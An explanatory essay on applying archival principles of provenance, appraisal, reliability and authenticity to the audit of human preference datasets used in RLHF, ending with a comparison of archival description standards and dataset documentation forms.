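# Archival Provenance and Appraisal for Human Preference Datasets

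## Preference datasets, archival principles and what an audit must establish

A human preference dataset is a collection of comparisons that developers use to train or evaluate AI models. Each comparison contains a prompt, two or more candidate answers, and a label recording which answer a person judged better. Developers rely on such data because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two. The annotators who provide the labels may be paid workers, study participants or volunteers.

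Records mean little to an outsider who does not know who made them, in the course of what activity, and what has happened to them since. Archivists have worked on this problem since the nineteenth century. They call these circumstances provenance, and they have built rules around it for grouping records, ordering them, choosing which to keep and documenting who has held them. An outside auditor of a preference dataset needs the same kind of account, because the label "answer A is better" is weak evidence of anything until the auditor knows who gave it and under what instructions.

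Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Lambert adds that data companies' default contracts often forbid buyers to release the data.

### From a comparison to a trained model

The main use of comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect comparisons and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number predicting how well people will like the answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores from the reward model, usually with a penalty that keeps it close to the model from the first step.

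Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and it makes the probability that a judge picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ depend only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 2 about 0.88. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ averaged over the dataset. Suppose the current scores put answer A two points above answer B. A label for A then adds a loss of 0.13, while a label for B adds 2.13 and leads to a correction about seven times as strong. A mistaken label therefore causes the largest corrections on comparisons that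 the reward model had right.

This formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. Labels are also relative. As Lambert points out, the annotator only preferred the chosen answer to the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Interpreting a label therefore requires knowing what the rejected answer was and how it came to be in the comparison.

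Some of the information annotators enter never reaches the training formula. Many interfaces have annotators rate how strong their preference is, for instance on a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". The AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale in its early work, which has no midpoint for a tie. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to a choice of A or B for training, and a released file may contain only the reduced labels. Direct Preference Optimization, a popular alternative to RLHF's two training stages, trains the language model directly on the comparisons without a reward model, but it usually starts from the same reduced labels.

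### Three distributions in one file

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, split the process that produces a comparison into three parts. A prompt $x$ comes from a prompt distribution $\mu$. A language model $\pi$ then generates two answers to it, independently of each other. A label $c$ comes from a preference distribution $p^*$, which fixes how probable it is that either answer wins. Multiplied together:

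$$P(x, y_1, y_2, c) = \mu(x)\;\pi(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi(y_2 \mid x)\;p^*(c \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

Each factor corresponds to facts that someone could have recorded: where the prompts came from, which model answered them, and who judged the answers and how. A file of comparisons contains samples from all three distributions but does not necessarily describe any of them.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the same factors but ties $p^*$ to a population of human evaluators. Under that interpretation, many files lack the labels needed to tell disagreement between annotators from uncertainty within each one. Suppose the first answer to a prompt wins with probability 0.7. Seven in ten annotators might always choose it while the other three never do, or every annotator might find the choice close and choose it seven times in ten. Only repeated labels with annotator identifiers can distinguish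 these cases. Kim and colleagues note that in many practical settings each pair has a single binary label, which is one draw from the distribution.

They also argue that the three factors deserve different treatment. Prompts and answers come from a process that developers understand and control, so uncertainty about them shrinks as data accumulate. Preferences stay noisy however many are collected, because people are subjective and the same annotator may judge differently at another time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives examples: an annotator may favour an answer because its length makes it look helpful, or reward confidence in an answer that is wrong. The argument is a convincing guide to where a training method needs protection, but an auditor can't rely on it, because the developer controls $\mu$ and $\pi$, while an outsider sees only their output and whatever the developer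 chose to record about them.

Both answers in the formula also come from the same $\pi$. Several popular datasets instead collect answers from different models, so each answer has its own $\pi$. If annotators tend to prefer one model's answers, the comparisons alone may not show whether they liked the content or that model's style. Telling these apart requires a record of which model wrote each answer.

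### Why collection comes in rounds

Developers who can afford it collect comparisons in rounds and train the model between rounds. The main reason, according to Lambert, is that comparisons help most when the answers in them come from the current model or a close relative, because models differ in their writing patterns. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains why a reward model becomes outdated. The score it gives an answer gets its meaning from comparisons with other answers, so it depends on which answers the training data contained. Further training moves the language model's answers away from that set, and developers have to train a new reward model on fresh answers and labels. Lambert concedes that there is little public documentation of this need. Part of the evidence is indirect and comes from published reports on early versions of Anthropic's Claude and on Meta's Llama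 2, which describe several stages of RLHF that each helped the final model.

In Lambert's example, a contract for preference data costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with a delivery every week. The buyer and the data company use the first weeks for calibration, working out what data they want and how to get it. Both expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. By the fourth or fifth week the data should be visibly improving the model, though a team doing this for the first time may see no gain and still have to keep collecting until the contract ends. Llama 2's developers collected data in fourteen stages.

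Every factor in the formula can change between rounds of collection, so each round $t$ has its own $\mu_t$, $\pi_t$ and $p^*_t$. The prompts follow new priorities, the model is a later version, and the label distribution shifts when someone revises the instructions or different people do the judging. Kim and colleagues count the constant renewal of prompts and answers as a further reason not to worry about noise in them. But an auditor has to establish the same facts separately for each round, and a file without round numbers only shows the rounds mixed together.

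### Provenance, fonds and original order

On 24 April 1841 the French Ministry of the Interior issued a circular, written by Natalis de Wailly of the national archives, instructing local archivists to group all the documents that came from one body, organisation, family or individual. Such a group is called a fonds. The instruction became the basic rule of modern archives, respect des fonds, which is to keep one creator's records apart from another's. Inside a fonds, the French still sorted papers by year or by subject. In 1881 the Prussian State Archives went further and had archivists preserve the creator's arrangement of the records, now called original order.

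Three Dutch archivists, Samuel Muller, Johan Feith and Robert Fruin, spread both rules abroad through a manual published in 1898. The Canadian archivist Terry Cook recounts in *What is Past is Prologue* (1997) that the Dutch archivists' association debated each of the manual's hundred rules, and that an international congress in Brussels endorsed the manual's principles in 1910. Muller, Feith and Fruin instructed archivists to follow the organisation of the office that had produced the records, rather than impose an arrangement by date, place or subject.

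The order of records matters because it is evidence. A clerk who files a complaint next to the decision that answered it records a connection that neither paper mentions, and an archivist who later re-sorts the papers by subject destroys that record. Sorting a preference dataset by topic has the same effect. Coding questions from three rounds end up side by side, and the reader can no longer see that annotators judged a third of them under older instructions and with answers from a weaker model.

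Two further practices build on these rules. The chain of custody is an unbroken account of who has held the records and what each holder did to them. Archival description is a structured account of the records and their context that lets someone who was not there find and interpret them. Archivists describe the fonds as a whole and then each series, the group of records that one activity produced, so they don't have to repeat the full background for every record. This is also useful for a dataset with a million rows.

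The old rules are difficult to apply to preference datasets. Cook points out that the Dutch authors knew medieval documents and the registries of stable, well-run administrations, and so could assume that the filing system mirrored the organisation. That assumption fails in modern organisations, where many offices keep many systems. It is even less suited to a preference dataset, because the developer's model generates the answers, a data company recruits the annotators, and the two firms agree the instructions between them. The question of which firm is *the* creator may have no good answer. Cook's remedy is to tie provenance more to the functions people carry out than to a named office, which suits data with several makers much better.

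### Who decides what to keep

Archivists who keep records together by source must still decide which ones to keep. They call that decision appraisal, and they have argued over it for a century.

Hilary Jenkinson of the Public Record Office in London took the strictest position, in a 1922 manual. Jenkinson argued that records are impartial evidence because administrators make them to get business done, and that an archivist who selects among them mixes personal judgement into the evidence. Jenkinson concluded that archivists should keep what they receive and leave any destruction to the administrator who made the records. Jenkinson knew how much paper was coming, and repeated an estimate that the records of the First World War equalled in bulk everything the Public Record Office then held. Cook, whose history of the dispute also argues one side of it, objects that the rule lets creators destroy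 unfavourable evidence, and says it would have allowed the US presidents Richard Nixon and George Bush to destroy records of their own actions.

Most preference data today are kept under Jenkinson's arrangement, since the developer alone decides which batches survive. Jenkinson trusted administrators with this decision only if they did not think of themselves as producing evidence for posterity. A company that publishes a dataset, or expects a regulator to ask for one, does not meet that condition because it has an outside reader in mind.

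T. R. Schellenberg of the US National Archives was responding to the volume of federal records. The institution had inherited about a million metres of them at its founding in 1934, and by 1943 the total was growing by some 600,000 metres a year. In a bulletin for archivists who had to choose what to keep, Schellenberg (1956) separates the primary value of records, which is their use to the agency that made them, from their secondary value, which is their use to everyone else. He divides secondary value into evidential value, which comes from what records show about how the agency was organised and worked, and informational value, which comes from what they contain about the people, things and events the agency dealt with. He warns that the two overlap, and that by "evidential" he does not mean Jenkinson's idea that unbroken custody gives records a special quality as evidence.

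The distinction between informational and evidential value works well for the records of a labelling project. The comparisons contain information about what people prefer, while the instructions, recruitment terms, filtering rules and correspondence with the data company are evidence of how the project worked. A developer who publishes the comparisons and deletes the rest keeps informational value but loses nearly all the evidential value, including what anyone would need to interpret the comparisons.

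Several of Schellenberg's observations about government offices also apply to preference datasets. Schellenberg argues that superseded policies are worth keeping because they "serve to explain and give meaning to the change", and the same is true of annotators' outdated instructions. Agencies' periodic reports are a poor substitute for their files because they are brief and seldom critical of the agency. A developer's technical report on its own model has the same weakness. Important matters also tend to be less well documented than trivial ones, because people settle them in meetings or by telephone. If a developer phones a data company three weeks into labeling and asks for more tolerance of blunt answers, the labels will change and there may be no record of why.

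Cook's own proposal, which the National Archives of Canada adopted in 1991, reverses the order of work. Archivists first study an organisation's functions, programmes and activities and decide which of these deserve a record, and then turn to the documents. The method is a reaction against American archivists who had come to select records by what historians were likely to ask for. Gerald Ham, one of their critics, said that this made the archivist a weathervane for academic fashion. Auditors of preference data could make the same mistake. They may look for political slant this year and flattery the next, and records chosen for the first purpose may be useless for the second.

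Cook's approach requires someone to know the organisation from the inside before judging its papers, and an outside auditor lacks that knowledge. Even so, it gives the auditor the best starting point of the three. Making a preference dataset involves a few functions that are much the same everywhere: choosing prompts, generating answers, writing instructions, recruiting and paying annotators, filtering the results, merging files and training a model. An auditor can ask for a record of each before seeing any documents, and can then tell which records are missing. Starting from the released file hides these gaps, because nothing in the file indicates what is absent.

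### Reliable records and authentic records

Even if the developer hands over every record, the auditor has two separate reasons to doubt them. The records may have been inaccurate when they were made, or someone may have altered them later. Archivists distinguish these, roughly, as problems of reliability and authenticity, respectively.

Luciana Duranti's *Reliability and Authenticity* (1995) defines the terms more carefully. A record is reliable when a reader can treat it as the fact it is evidence of, as officials do with a certificate of citizenship. Its reliability depends on how complete its form is and how much control there was over the procedure that created it. A record is authentic when it is what it purports to be and no one has manipulated or replaced it since its completion. Duranti reserves "genuineness" for the idea nearest to truthfulness, and allows a reader to presume it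 when a record is both reliable and authentic.

Reliability is a matter of degree, and a record does not have to be an original to be reliable. A memo that a manager signs and routes through a records office is more reliable than the same words in an uncontrolled e-mail. Roman municipal officials copied private agreements into public registers under a set procedure, and their copies could be more reliable than the originals. Proving that a record is authentic does not make it more reliable. An e-mail that nobody controlled at its creation remains unreliable even if someone later seals or time-stamps it. Duranti complains that makers of electronic records put their effort into seals and stamps while their record-making grew careless, and concludes that "authentic, unreliable records are of no use".

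Under later definitions, different people are responsible for reliability and authenticity. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes a 2008 framework that makes reliability the sole responsibility of the record's creator, so no archive, hosting platform or auditor can add it afterwards. In a definition quoted in a Society of American Archivists (SAA) glossary, a record's authenticity also covers "the history of its transmission, maintenance, and custody", which later holders can document.

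The distinction separates two kinds of noise in preference data that are easily confused. A label is evidence that a certain annotator, on a certain day and under certain instructions, chose A over B. The record of that choice can be reliable even if the annotator would choose B tomorrow or A is full of errors. Good records make annotators' inconsistency visible, but a file containing only the labels doesn't distinguish it from faults in the procedure that make the records unreliable, as when an annotator clicks through without reading or software attaches a label to the wrong pair.

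Duranti names the date and the signature as the elements of form that record systems most often require. The standard row of a preference dataset has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, but no date or signature, so by that measure it is an incomplete record even when every word in it is accurate. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, does not supply the missing elements. A hash gives fixity, which is evidence that the file has not changed since a given moment, but it does not show whether the labels are any good.

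Duranti calls a record complete when it has the elements that the surrounding legal and social system requires. Those requirements developed over centuries for notarial deeds. Nobody has settled them for preference labels, so an auditor has to specify what a complete account would contain.

### The five audit questions

An outsider who wants to rely on a preference dataset, or to challenge a developer's reliance on one, needs answers to five questions:

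1. Who judged, and on what terms?
2. What instructions were in force?
3. Which models and settings produced the answers?
4. What was discarded, relabelled or merged, by whom and why?
5. Is this the file that was collected, and did the named model train on it?

Questions 1 and 2 concern the label distribution $p^*$. Even specialists make mistakes about who judged. UltraFeedback is a widely used dataset whose ratings came from a language model, and Lambert calls it the first prominent synthetic preference dataset. Kim and colleagues cite it in their introduction among datasets with machine-made labels, but in their experiments they describe it as 60,000 "top-quality human pairwise preference annotations". If a careful research team can lose track of whether the judges were human within one paper, the data needs a description that stays with it. The terms on which the judges worked also matter.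 Lambert asks whether professional annotators follow the instructions or their own values, whether volunteers would judge differently, and whether the repetitive work itself shifts people's preferences. Studying these questions requires knowing who was paid, by whom and for what.

Instructions for annotators are long documents with priorities and corner cases. The instructions OpenAI released for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, remain a popular example. An auditor needs every version and the dates it applied, because each label should be judged against the instructions in force when it was made. Outsiders also need these texts for a basic check on RLHF, which is whether the finished model behaves the way annotators were instructed to prefer. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave, but Lambert observes that outsiders do not know how that document translates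 into data collection.

Question 3 covers the factor $\pi$. When developers collect from a new version of a model every round, the model's name is not specific enough. The record has to identify the version and anything else that shaped its output, such as the sampling temperature (how much randomness enters the choice of words) and any hidden instructions that preceded the user's prompt. Because a reward model's scores depend on the answers it learned from, an auditor can also use this information to determine which later models the dataset could sensibly have been used to train.

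Question 4 covers appraisal and also lineage, the record of which datasets were copied, filtered or merged to make another. Discarding data is routine when the early batches of a contract are used for calibration, so an auditor should expect a good account of it and be suspicious if there is none. A good account describes what was discarded and gives the decision, its context and the analysis behind it. Processing can also create rows that look like a choice between two answers when no judge compared them. UltraFeedback and its derivatives, for example, built pairs from scores for single answers by matching the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

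Question 5 combines two checks, one much harder than the other. The first is whether a file is the one that came out of collection, which is a matter of fixity and custody. If a developer publishes a hash on the day a round closes, anyone can later confirm that their copy is the same. The second is whether the named model trained on that file, which no property of the dataset can establish. Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but not that a training program read either of them or that it read nothing else. For that, an auditor needs records of the training run. The developer makes and holds those records, so their reliability depends on how strictly the developer controlled their creation.

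## Proposals to treat machine-learning data as archives

Since 2020, several groups of researchers have proposed that machine-learning developers adopt archivists' methods. Most had web text and images in mind, and they rarely mention preference data. Their work is still relevant to the five audit questions because it concerns who decides what goes into a dataset and whether anyone records the decision.

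### Deciding what to collect

Much of the later work builds on *Lessons from Archives*, in which Jo and Gebru (2020) criticize researchers for starting from whatever data is easy to get, an approach they call laissez-faire. Among the papers accepted at one language-processing conference in 2019, they counted at least seven on Twitter, five on "social media" text and nine on online news. They contrast this with archives that have curators, which they call "interventionist". These archives begin with a mission statement of what they exist to collect, then look for material that fits it and turn away the rest.

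Their example is the Hoover archives at Stanford, which collect material on twentieth-century wars and revolutions. From an interview with the archivists, Jo and Gebru set out four levels of decision:

1. **Mission statement.** A committee settles which topics the archive is concerned with.
2. **Collection development policy.** A committee turns the mission into rules about what the archive collects, what it leaves out, and where and how staff should search.
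3. **Appraisal.** A professional curator judges a particular body of sources by its fit with the mission, its rarity, the authenticity of its provenance and its value to future generations.
4. **Processing.** Staff go through the material by folder or document, index it and update the finding aid, which is the guide that tells readers what a collection holds. They may still discard items that are private or irrelevant.

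Archivists record these decisions as they make them. Jo and Gebru call such layers of review and record-keeping "unheard of" in machine-learning data collection.

The four levels fit a preference dataset quite well. A developer decides which behaviour it wants to improve, then agrees with a data company on which prompts to use and which annotators to recruit. It accepts or rejects each weekly batch and filters individual comparisons out of the batches it accepts. An auditor who learns only that the developer "filtered for quality" can't tell at which level the filtering happened. The level matters because rejecting a batch may remove all the work one group of annotators did under one version of the instructions, while filtering out individual comparisons usually leaves some of that work in the dataset.

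Jo and Gebru also want full-time data curators who answer to a professional body with a code of ethics. An archivist who breaks the code can lose membership, and many associations have panels that hear complaints. This gives archivists some backing when an employer wants to lower standards. A similar body would be a useful check on a developer who alone decides which batches to keep, but it depends on a profession that machine learning doesn't have. Jo and Gebru also concede that archives themselves have found no foolproof way to enforce their codes.

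Jo and Gebru's remarks on crowdsourced labels are brief, but they come closest to addressing preference data. Most crowdsourcing projects offer a fixed set of labels, which confines participants to options the researchers thought of. An annotator who thinks both answers are harmful, for example, may still have to pick A or B. Jo and Gebru point to the US census, which offered three racial categories in 1860 and eight in 1890. Just as a historian comparing counts from those two years needs the census forms, an auditor comparing two rounds of labels needs to know which options annotators had in each.

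The evidence behind these proposals is thin. Jo and Gebru relied on one interview, the published policies and codes of various archives, and a thought experiment in which they wrote a mission statement for WebText, the dataset OpenAI used to train GPT-2. They didn't test whether their measures improve a dataset, and they acknowledge that staff and documentation are expensive at scale. Archives may also be less exemplary than Jo and Gebru suggest. Frances Corry of the University of Pittsburgh has asked whether practices from AI could help archives "finally tell users the story behind a collection", in an article that Pejathaya (2026) summarises in *New Open-Access Article*.

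### Filtering as appraisal

OpenAI built WebText from about eight million documents that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links from posts with at least three net upvotes. Jo and Gebru describe this as almost completely non-interventionist. Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024) call the same rule appraisal in *An archival perspective on pretraining data*. Their reading is more useful to an auditor because a rule that keeps some pages and drops others is a decision about value, whether a curator or a script applies it.

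Pretraining data is the mass of text from which a language model first learns, before any RLHF. Desai and colleagues call these corpora informal archives because their makers select cultural material, describe it and control access to it, and because a corpus may end up holding the only surviving copy of a deleted web page. They compare four of them, on points that include the following:

| Dataset and maker | Quality | Toxic language | Private information | Documentation |
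|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebText (OpenAI) | Links from Reddit posts with three or more net upvotes | Blocklist for sexually explicit and other offensive content | No public account | List of the most frequent web domains |
| The Pile (EleutherAI) | Off-the-shelf filter for web text, none for other sources | Mostly described, seldom removed | Stress on all data being public | Some detail on each source, with some code |
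| ROOTS (BigScience) | Rules against repetitive text, search-engine spam and page code | Removal of documents with a high share of flagged terms | Removal of email addresses, social media handles and IP addresses | Many appraisal decisions, plus a search tool |
| Dolma (Allen Institute for AI) | Rules, some taken from earlier projects | Classifiers and rules adapted to each source | Removal of email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, with further removals on request | Many appraisal decisions, plus code to repeat the process |

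Each choice in the table looks technical but also affects whose writing is included. The best evidence comes from C4, another web corpus, which excluded every page containing any word on a list of "bad words". According to Desai and colleagues, a later investigation found that the rule let harmful language through and disproportionately removed text that mentioned sexual minorities or was written in African American English. Other researchers found that filters trained to prefer text resembling Wikipedia select against writing from poorer, less educated and rural areas.

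Investigators could discover this because C4's source, the Common Crawl archive of web pages, is public and still contains the rejected pages. Preference data has no such public source. When a developer discards a comparison, the only other copy may be with the data company, so outsiders can't check what the filter removed. Desai and colleagues recommend that makers report how and why they chose and excluded data, even when they can't share the data itself. This is especially relevant to preference data, because contracts often forbid its release and an account of the decisions may be all an outsider can get.

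Some filters that make sense for web text would destroy evidence in a preference dataset. Makers of pretraining corpora remove duplicates, partly because models are more likely to reproduce text that appears many times in their training data. But when five annotators judge the same pair of answers, the near-identical rows are the only record of how much they disagreed. A standard deduplication script would keep one label and delete the other four.

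### Scoring datasets with a curation rubric

In *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can apply archival standards to machine-learning datasets in practice. They wrote a rubric with 19 elements in five groups, covering a dataset's scope, ethics, collection and labelling, quality, and management. Each element has a minimum standard, which documentation passes or fails, and a standard of excellence, which it meets fully, partly or not at all. Three graduate students with no background in digital curation then scored 25 datasets from the datasets track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They scored five datasets in a training round, then ten, five and five in later rounds, and the team revised the rubric between rounds.

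The raters struggled for four reasons, and an auditor would probably run into all of them. First, some words mean different things to engineers and archivists. To an engineer, reliability suggests consistent performance, so one rater gave full marks for it to a dataset with a permanent identifier and a maintenance plan, but archivists use the word to ask whether the data can stand for the facts it records. Second, some criteria left raters to use their own judgment, for example about whether a routine statement of possible harms was enough. Third, raters didn't know how closely to examine a dataset. A table in a standard file format passes a quick check, but nobody can use it properly unless its makers define every column. Fourth, raters were unsure how much of a dataset's history its makers should be responsible for.

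On the last point, Bhardwaj and colleagues draw on the chain of custody to propose that dataset makers should document everything they did themselves and cite other people's documentation for the rest. This would work well between a developer and a data company, as long as the company's documentation exists and an auditor can read it.

Disagreements fell from 32% of scores in the training round to 7% in the last. The team can't say how much of this came from a better rubric and how much from practice. In the last round, raters also read one another's scores and could change their own, which would raise agreement even if the rubric were no clearer. The improvement was also uneven. Raters never disagreed about whether makers had explained a dataset's purpose, but for authenticity, and for integrity (whether the data is complete and unaltered), they still disagreed on three of the last five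 datasets. An auditor needs those two elements to answer the fifth audit question, about whether a file is the one that was collected.

The pass rates come from the team's follow-up, *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (2024), whose rubric has 18 elements and no longer includes integrity. Raters scored 30 more datasets, dating from 2021 to 2023. The best met 86% of the minimum standards and the worst 39%. The pass rate was 93% each for documentation of collection, processing and annotation. No dataset passed on environmental footprint or on a statement of the makers' perspective. The median pass rate fell from 78% for the 2021 datasets to 61% for those of 2023, even though the conference had tightened its requirements. Because the sample has only about ten datasets a year, the safe conclusion is that documentation did not noticeably improve.

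A high score here means only that documentation exists, whether or not it is true. Every dataset met the minimum for reliability by describing what its data represented, but makers tended not to give outsiders a way to check the description. The first study also found that some makers filled in a standard form without answering its questions. For example, one team wrote "GitHub" when asked whether its dataset would be updated.

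Machine-readable metadata has since become common. *Croissant Baker* (2026) found it for 426 of the 497 papers in the 2025 datasets track. But *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) observes that the conference's policies still focus on descriptive metadata. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* found that the provenance of datasets in the track is often unclear because their makers don't clearly describe how they filtered and curated the data. A vague answer can still pass an automated check that a field is filled in.

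### Provenance beyond sources and licences

Emily Maemura, who studies data practices at the University of Illinois, thinks that much work on AI data defines provenance too narrowly. Her main example is the Data Provenance Initiative, a research project that traces where datasets came from and under which licences. Maemura read two of its papers closely to see how they use the terms "authenticity" and "creator". Authenticity mostly means being able to trace a file back to its source. The creators whose interests the project considers are mainly artists and writers who hold copyright, while "dataset creators" are the universities and companies that publish the data. The papers barely mention annotators, except to remark that their decisions are opaque. Maemura concludes that the project reduces provenance to lineage and rights holders, largely because lawsuits are the most pressing threat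 to AI developers.

She offers three lessons from archives in return. The first is that evidence is always partial and political, since people with particular interests decide what to create and keep. Verne Harris, who worked with South Africa's apartheid-era government records, describes what survives in an archive as a sliver of a sliver. The second is that a record has more creators than the law recognises. The third is that establishing provenance requires more than a documentation standard. Someone with training has to investigate how the data came about and interpret it, and organisations that adopt a standard without paying for that work will get little from it.

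The critique rests on a close reading of two papers. Tracing licences is still useful, because anyone who wants to reuse a dataset legally needs to know them. An auditor also shouldn't take the first lesson to its extreme, since a hash can show definitively whether someone altered a file after a certain date, even if all evidence may be partial. The NeurIPS datasets support the third lesson well, because their makers had the forms and still left out what mattered. The second lesson matters most for preference data, because a licence shows who owns the comparisons but not who made the judgements.

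### Consent that people can withdraw

The AiLECS Lab, run by Monash University with the Australian Federal Police, has put some of these ideas into practice. It develops software that detects images of child sexual abuse. Reports of suspected material in the United States rose from about 290,000 in 2011 to over 29 million in 2021, far more than investigators can look through. Training on the abuse images would ignore the wishes of the victims, and in Australia the police can't share the images with researchers. The lab is therefore assembling two other datasets, one of consensual adult pornography and one of ordinary pictures of children. Software that recognises sexual content and children can flag images that contain both.

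Earlier datasets of both kinds had used people's pictures without their specific consent. *The perpetual twilight of records* (Rolan and Lewis, 2024) describes the lab's alternative, VALID, a system for acquiring and managing collections. It is built around five conditions for consent: it must be free from coercion, come before any use of the data, follow a real exchange of information, apply to a specific purpose, and remain open to change or withdrawal. The last condition reflects the view that consent is a continuing relationship and that silence over the years doesn't amount to agreement. Rolan and Lewis present the work as a proof of concept and admit to struggling with the mental effort that repeated consent requests demand of people.

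Developers of preference datasets could meet several of these conditions more easily than web scrapers can, because annotators have to sign up and the data company knows how to reach them. Freedom from coercion is harder to ensure, because paid annotators, unlike volunteers who send in photographs, may lose their jobs if they refuse.

Withdrawal also conflicts with keeping evidence intact. Jenkinson held that removing any record damages the rest. Rolan and Lewis answer that no archive was ever complete, so a missing record doesn't necessarily destroy the value of the others. They cite survivors who were promised a right to confidentiality when they testified to Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, and who exercised it by having records destroyed. In preference data, the effect depends on which annotators withdraw. If those who disliked the instructions withdraw more often, the remaining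 labels will overstate how well annotators agreed with the instructions. Deleting labels also doesn't undo training that has already happened. A developer can respect a withdrawal and still record its date, the round it affected and the number of comparisons removed.

### What changes when labels are commissioned

People wrote most web pages for reasons other than training models, which gives web text some of the impartiality Jenkinson valued in administrative records. A preference label, by contrast, exists only because a developer wanted it, so the developer's purpose shapes it from the start.

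A preference label is the joint product of an annotator, a model, and whoever wrote the annotation instructions. Suppose a model produces a cautious answer and a blunt answer to a medical question. If the instructions favour caution in March and are revised in April to favour directness, the same conscientious annotator may choose the cautious answer in March and the blunt one in April. If the model had produced two cautious answers, no label could have recorded a preference for bluntness.

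Archivists have ways of describing records with several creators. The Canadian archivist Tom Nesmith studied a journal that the fur trader Johann Steinbruck wrote on birchbark in 1802 and 1803. In Nesmith's account, the journal's provenance includes the Aboriginal communities whose practice of writing on bark Steinbruck adopted, the family that kept the journal, and the editors and translators who later published it. Amy Wickner goes further and includes corporations and "technical agents" among a record's co-creators. Maemura suggests that research on AI data should treat annotators as co-creators and study their backgrounds and how they interpret their task. Calling a model a co-creator means that a description without the model version is as incomplete as one without the annotators, but it does not make the model responsible for the record.

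A record's creator is supposed to be responsible for its reliability, but when three or more parties share authorship, each can blame another. The data company can say it followed the instructions, the annotators that they did as they were told, and the developer that it never saw the labelling. The developer is the best candidate to answer for the whole record, since it commissions the labels and can write record-keeping duties into the contract. Annotators should count as creators when an auditor asks how a judgement came about, but they can't reasonably be held responsible for instructions they didn't help write.

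Treating filtering as appraisal also covers less of the process for preference data than for web text. By the time a developer filters its comparisons, it has already chosen the prompts, the models and the wording of the instructions, and so determined which preferences could appear. A complete log of discarded rows wouldn't record any of these choices. Rolan and Lewis offer a better starting point for commissioned data. In their view, a record crosses the archival threshold when someone deliberately takes on its protection, whether or not an archive has received it. For preference data, that can happen before the first label is collected, an opportunity that collectors of old web pages never have. Jo and Gebru's worry about cost is also less serious here, since one description of the instructions and the model can cover every comparison in a round.

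The archival scholar Michelle Caswell objects to the whole enterprise. In a 2023 position paper against treating archival collections as data, she argues that turning archives into data can strip them of context and meaning. Other archivists have also had difficulties with computational methods. In a talk, *Archives as Data and Data as Archives*, Maemura reports on workshops held to bring out the misunderstandings between the two sides.

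Caswell objects to converting existing archives into data, whereas these proposals treat data as archives. The objection still applies to preference datasets, because a row with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer is already the product of such a conversion. It began as a person reading two texts with a set of instructions, probably for pay and possibly under a time limit. Adding more columns may repeat the mistake, since a field that reads "trained professional annotators" is a poor replacement for the job advertisement, the training material and the questions annotators sent to their supervisors. Developers can avoid much of the loss by keeping those documents with the data. Even then, the records won't show how annotators understood their instructions, which developers can learn only by asking them while they still remember.

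## Dataset documentation forms compared with archival standards

Archivists and machine-learning researchers have each specified what a custodian should record about a body of material. The archivists' standards apply to records of every kind and treat custody, destruction and change over time thoroughly. The researchers' forms are for datasets and include direct questions about who collected the data and what uses it suits. Neither group designed its documentation for preference data, and no single standard or form covers all five audit questions.

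### Description from the fonds down

The prevailing approach to archival description comes from the International Council on Archives' *General International Standard Archival Description*, or *ISAD(G)* (2000). An archivist can apply its 26 elements at any level, from the fonds to series, files and single items, and each description links to the one above it.

The archivist uses the archival history element to record each transfer of ownership or custody, with dates, and any reuse or software migration that shaped the present arrangement. If nobody knows the history, the archivist has to record that. The National Library of Australia's entry for the papers of Eddie Mabo, the land-rights activist, is a good example. The papers arrived as a mixture of labelled files and loose sheets. Library staff sorted the loose sheets by theme and date but left most of Mabo's own files in their original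 folders, so a reader can tell Mabo's order from the library's.

Another element covers appraisal and destruction, "especially if they may affect the interpretation of the material". In September 1996 the archives of the French justice ministry thinned out old files on prisoners' conditional release. Staff kept every file on people serving criminal sentences of five years or more, and a random one in twenty of the rest. Historians who know this rule can count each surviving file from the second group as twenty. Otherwise they would greatly overestimate the share of serious offenders. A developer who keeps all the comparisons about medicine and a twentieth of the others creates the same problem, and could solve it by recording the rule in one sentence. The state archive in Florence goes further and still holds lists of the customs papers that officials threw out in the eighteenth and nineteenth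 centuries.

Archivists also record accruals, which are expected additions. Minnesota's attorney general, for instance, sends litigation files to the state's historical society every year, ten years after each case closes, in batches of about 50 cubic feet. The standard allows for a series that is still growing when it is first described, so it suits labels collected in rounds.

But only six of the 26 elements are essential for exchanging descriptions between countries: reference code, title, creator, dates, extent and level of description. A description of a preference dataset that gave only a name, an identifier, a company, a date range and a row count would nearly meet this minimum, but an auditor would learn almost nothing from it about how people made the labels.

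### Linking records to people, rules and software

In November 2023 the International Council on Archives' *Records in Contexts Conceptual Model* replaced *ISAD(G)* and three companion standards. It keeps the old hierarchy as an option but treats a description as a network. Archivists describe records, the agents involved with them, the activities that produced them and the rules in force as separate entities, and state the relations between them.

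Part of the motive was ethical, because a description organised around the fonds gives most attention to whoever accumulated the records and tends to hide the other people who made them. For preference data, that would mean a full account of the developer and a line about the annotators. The network can also describe a series documenting one activity that several groups carried out in succession. If a developer moves its labelling to another data company in the fourth round, for example, the network can record a new agent for the same activity.

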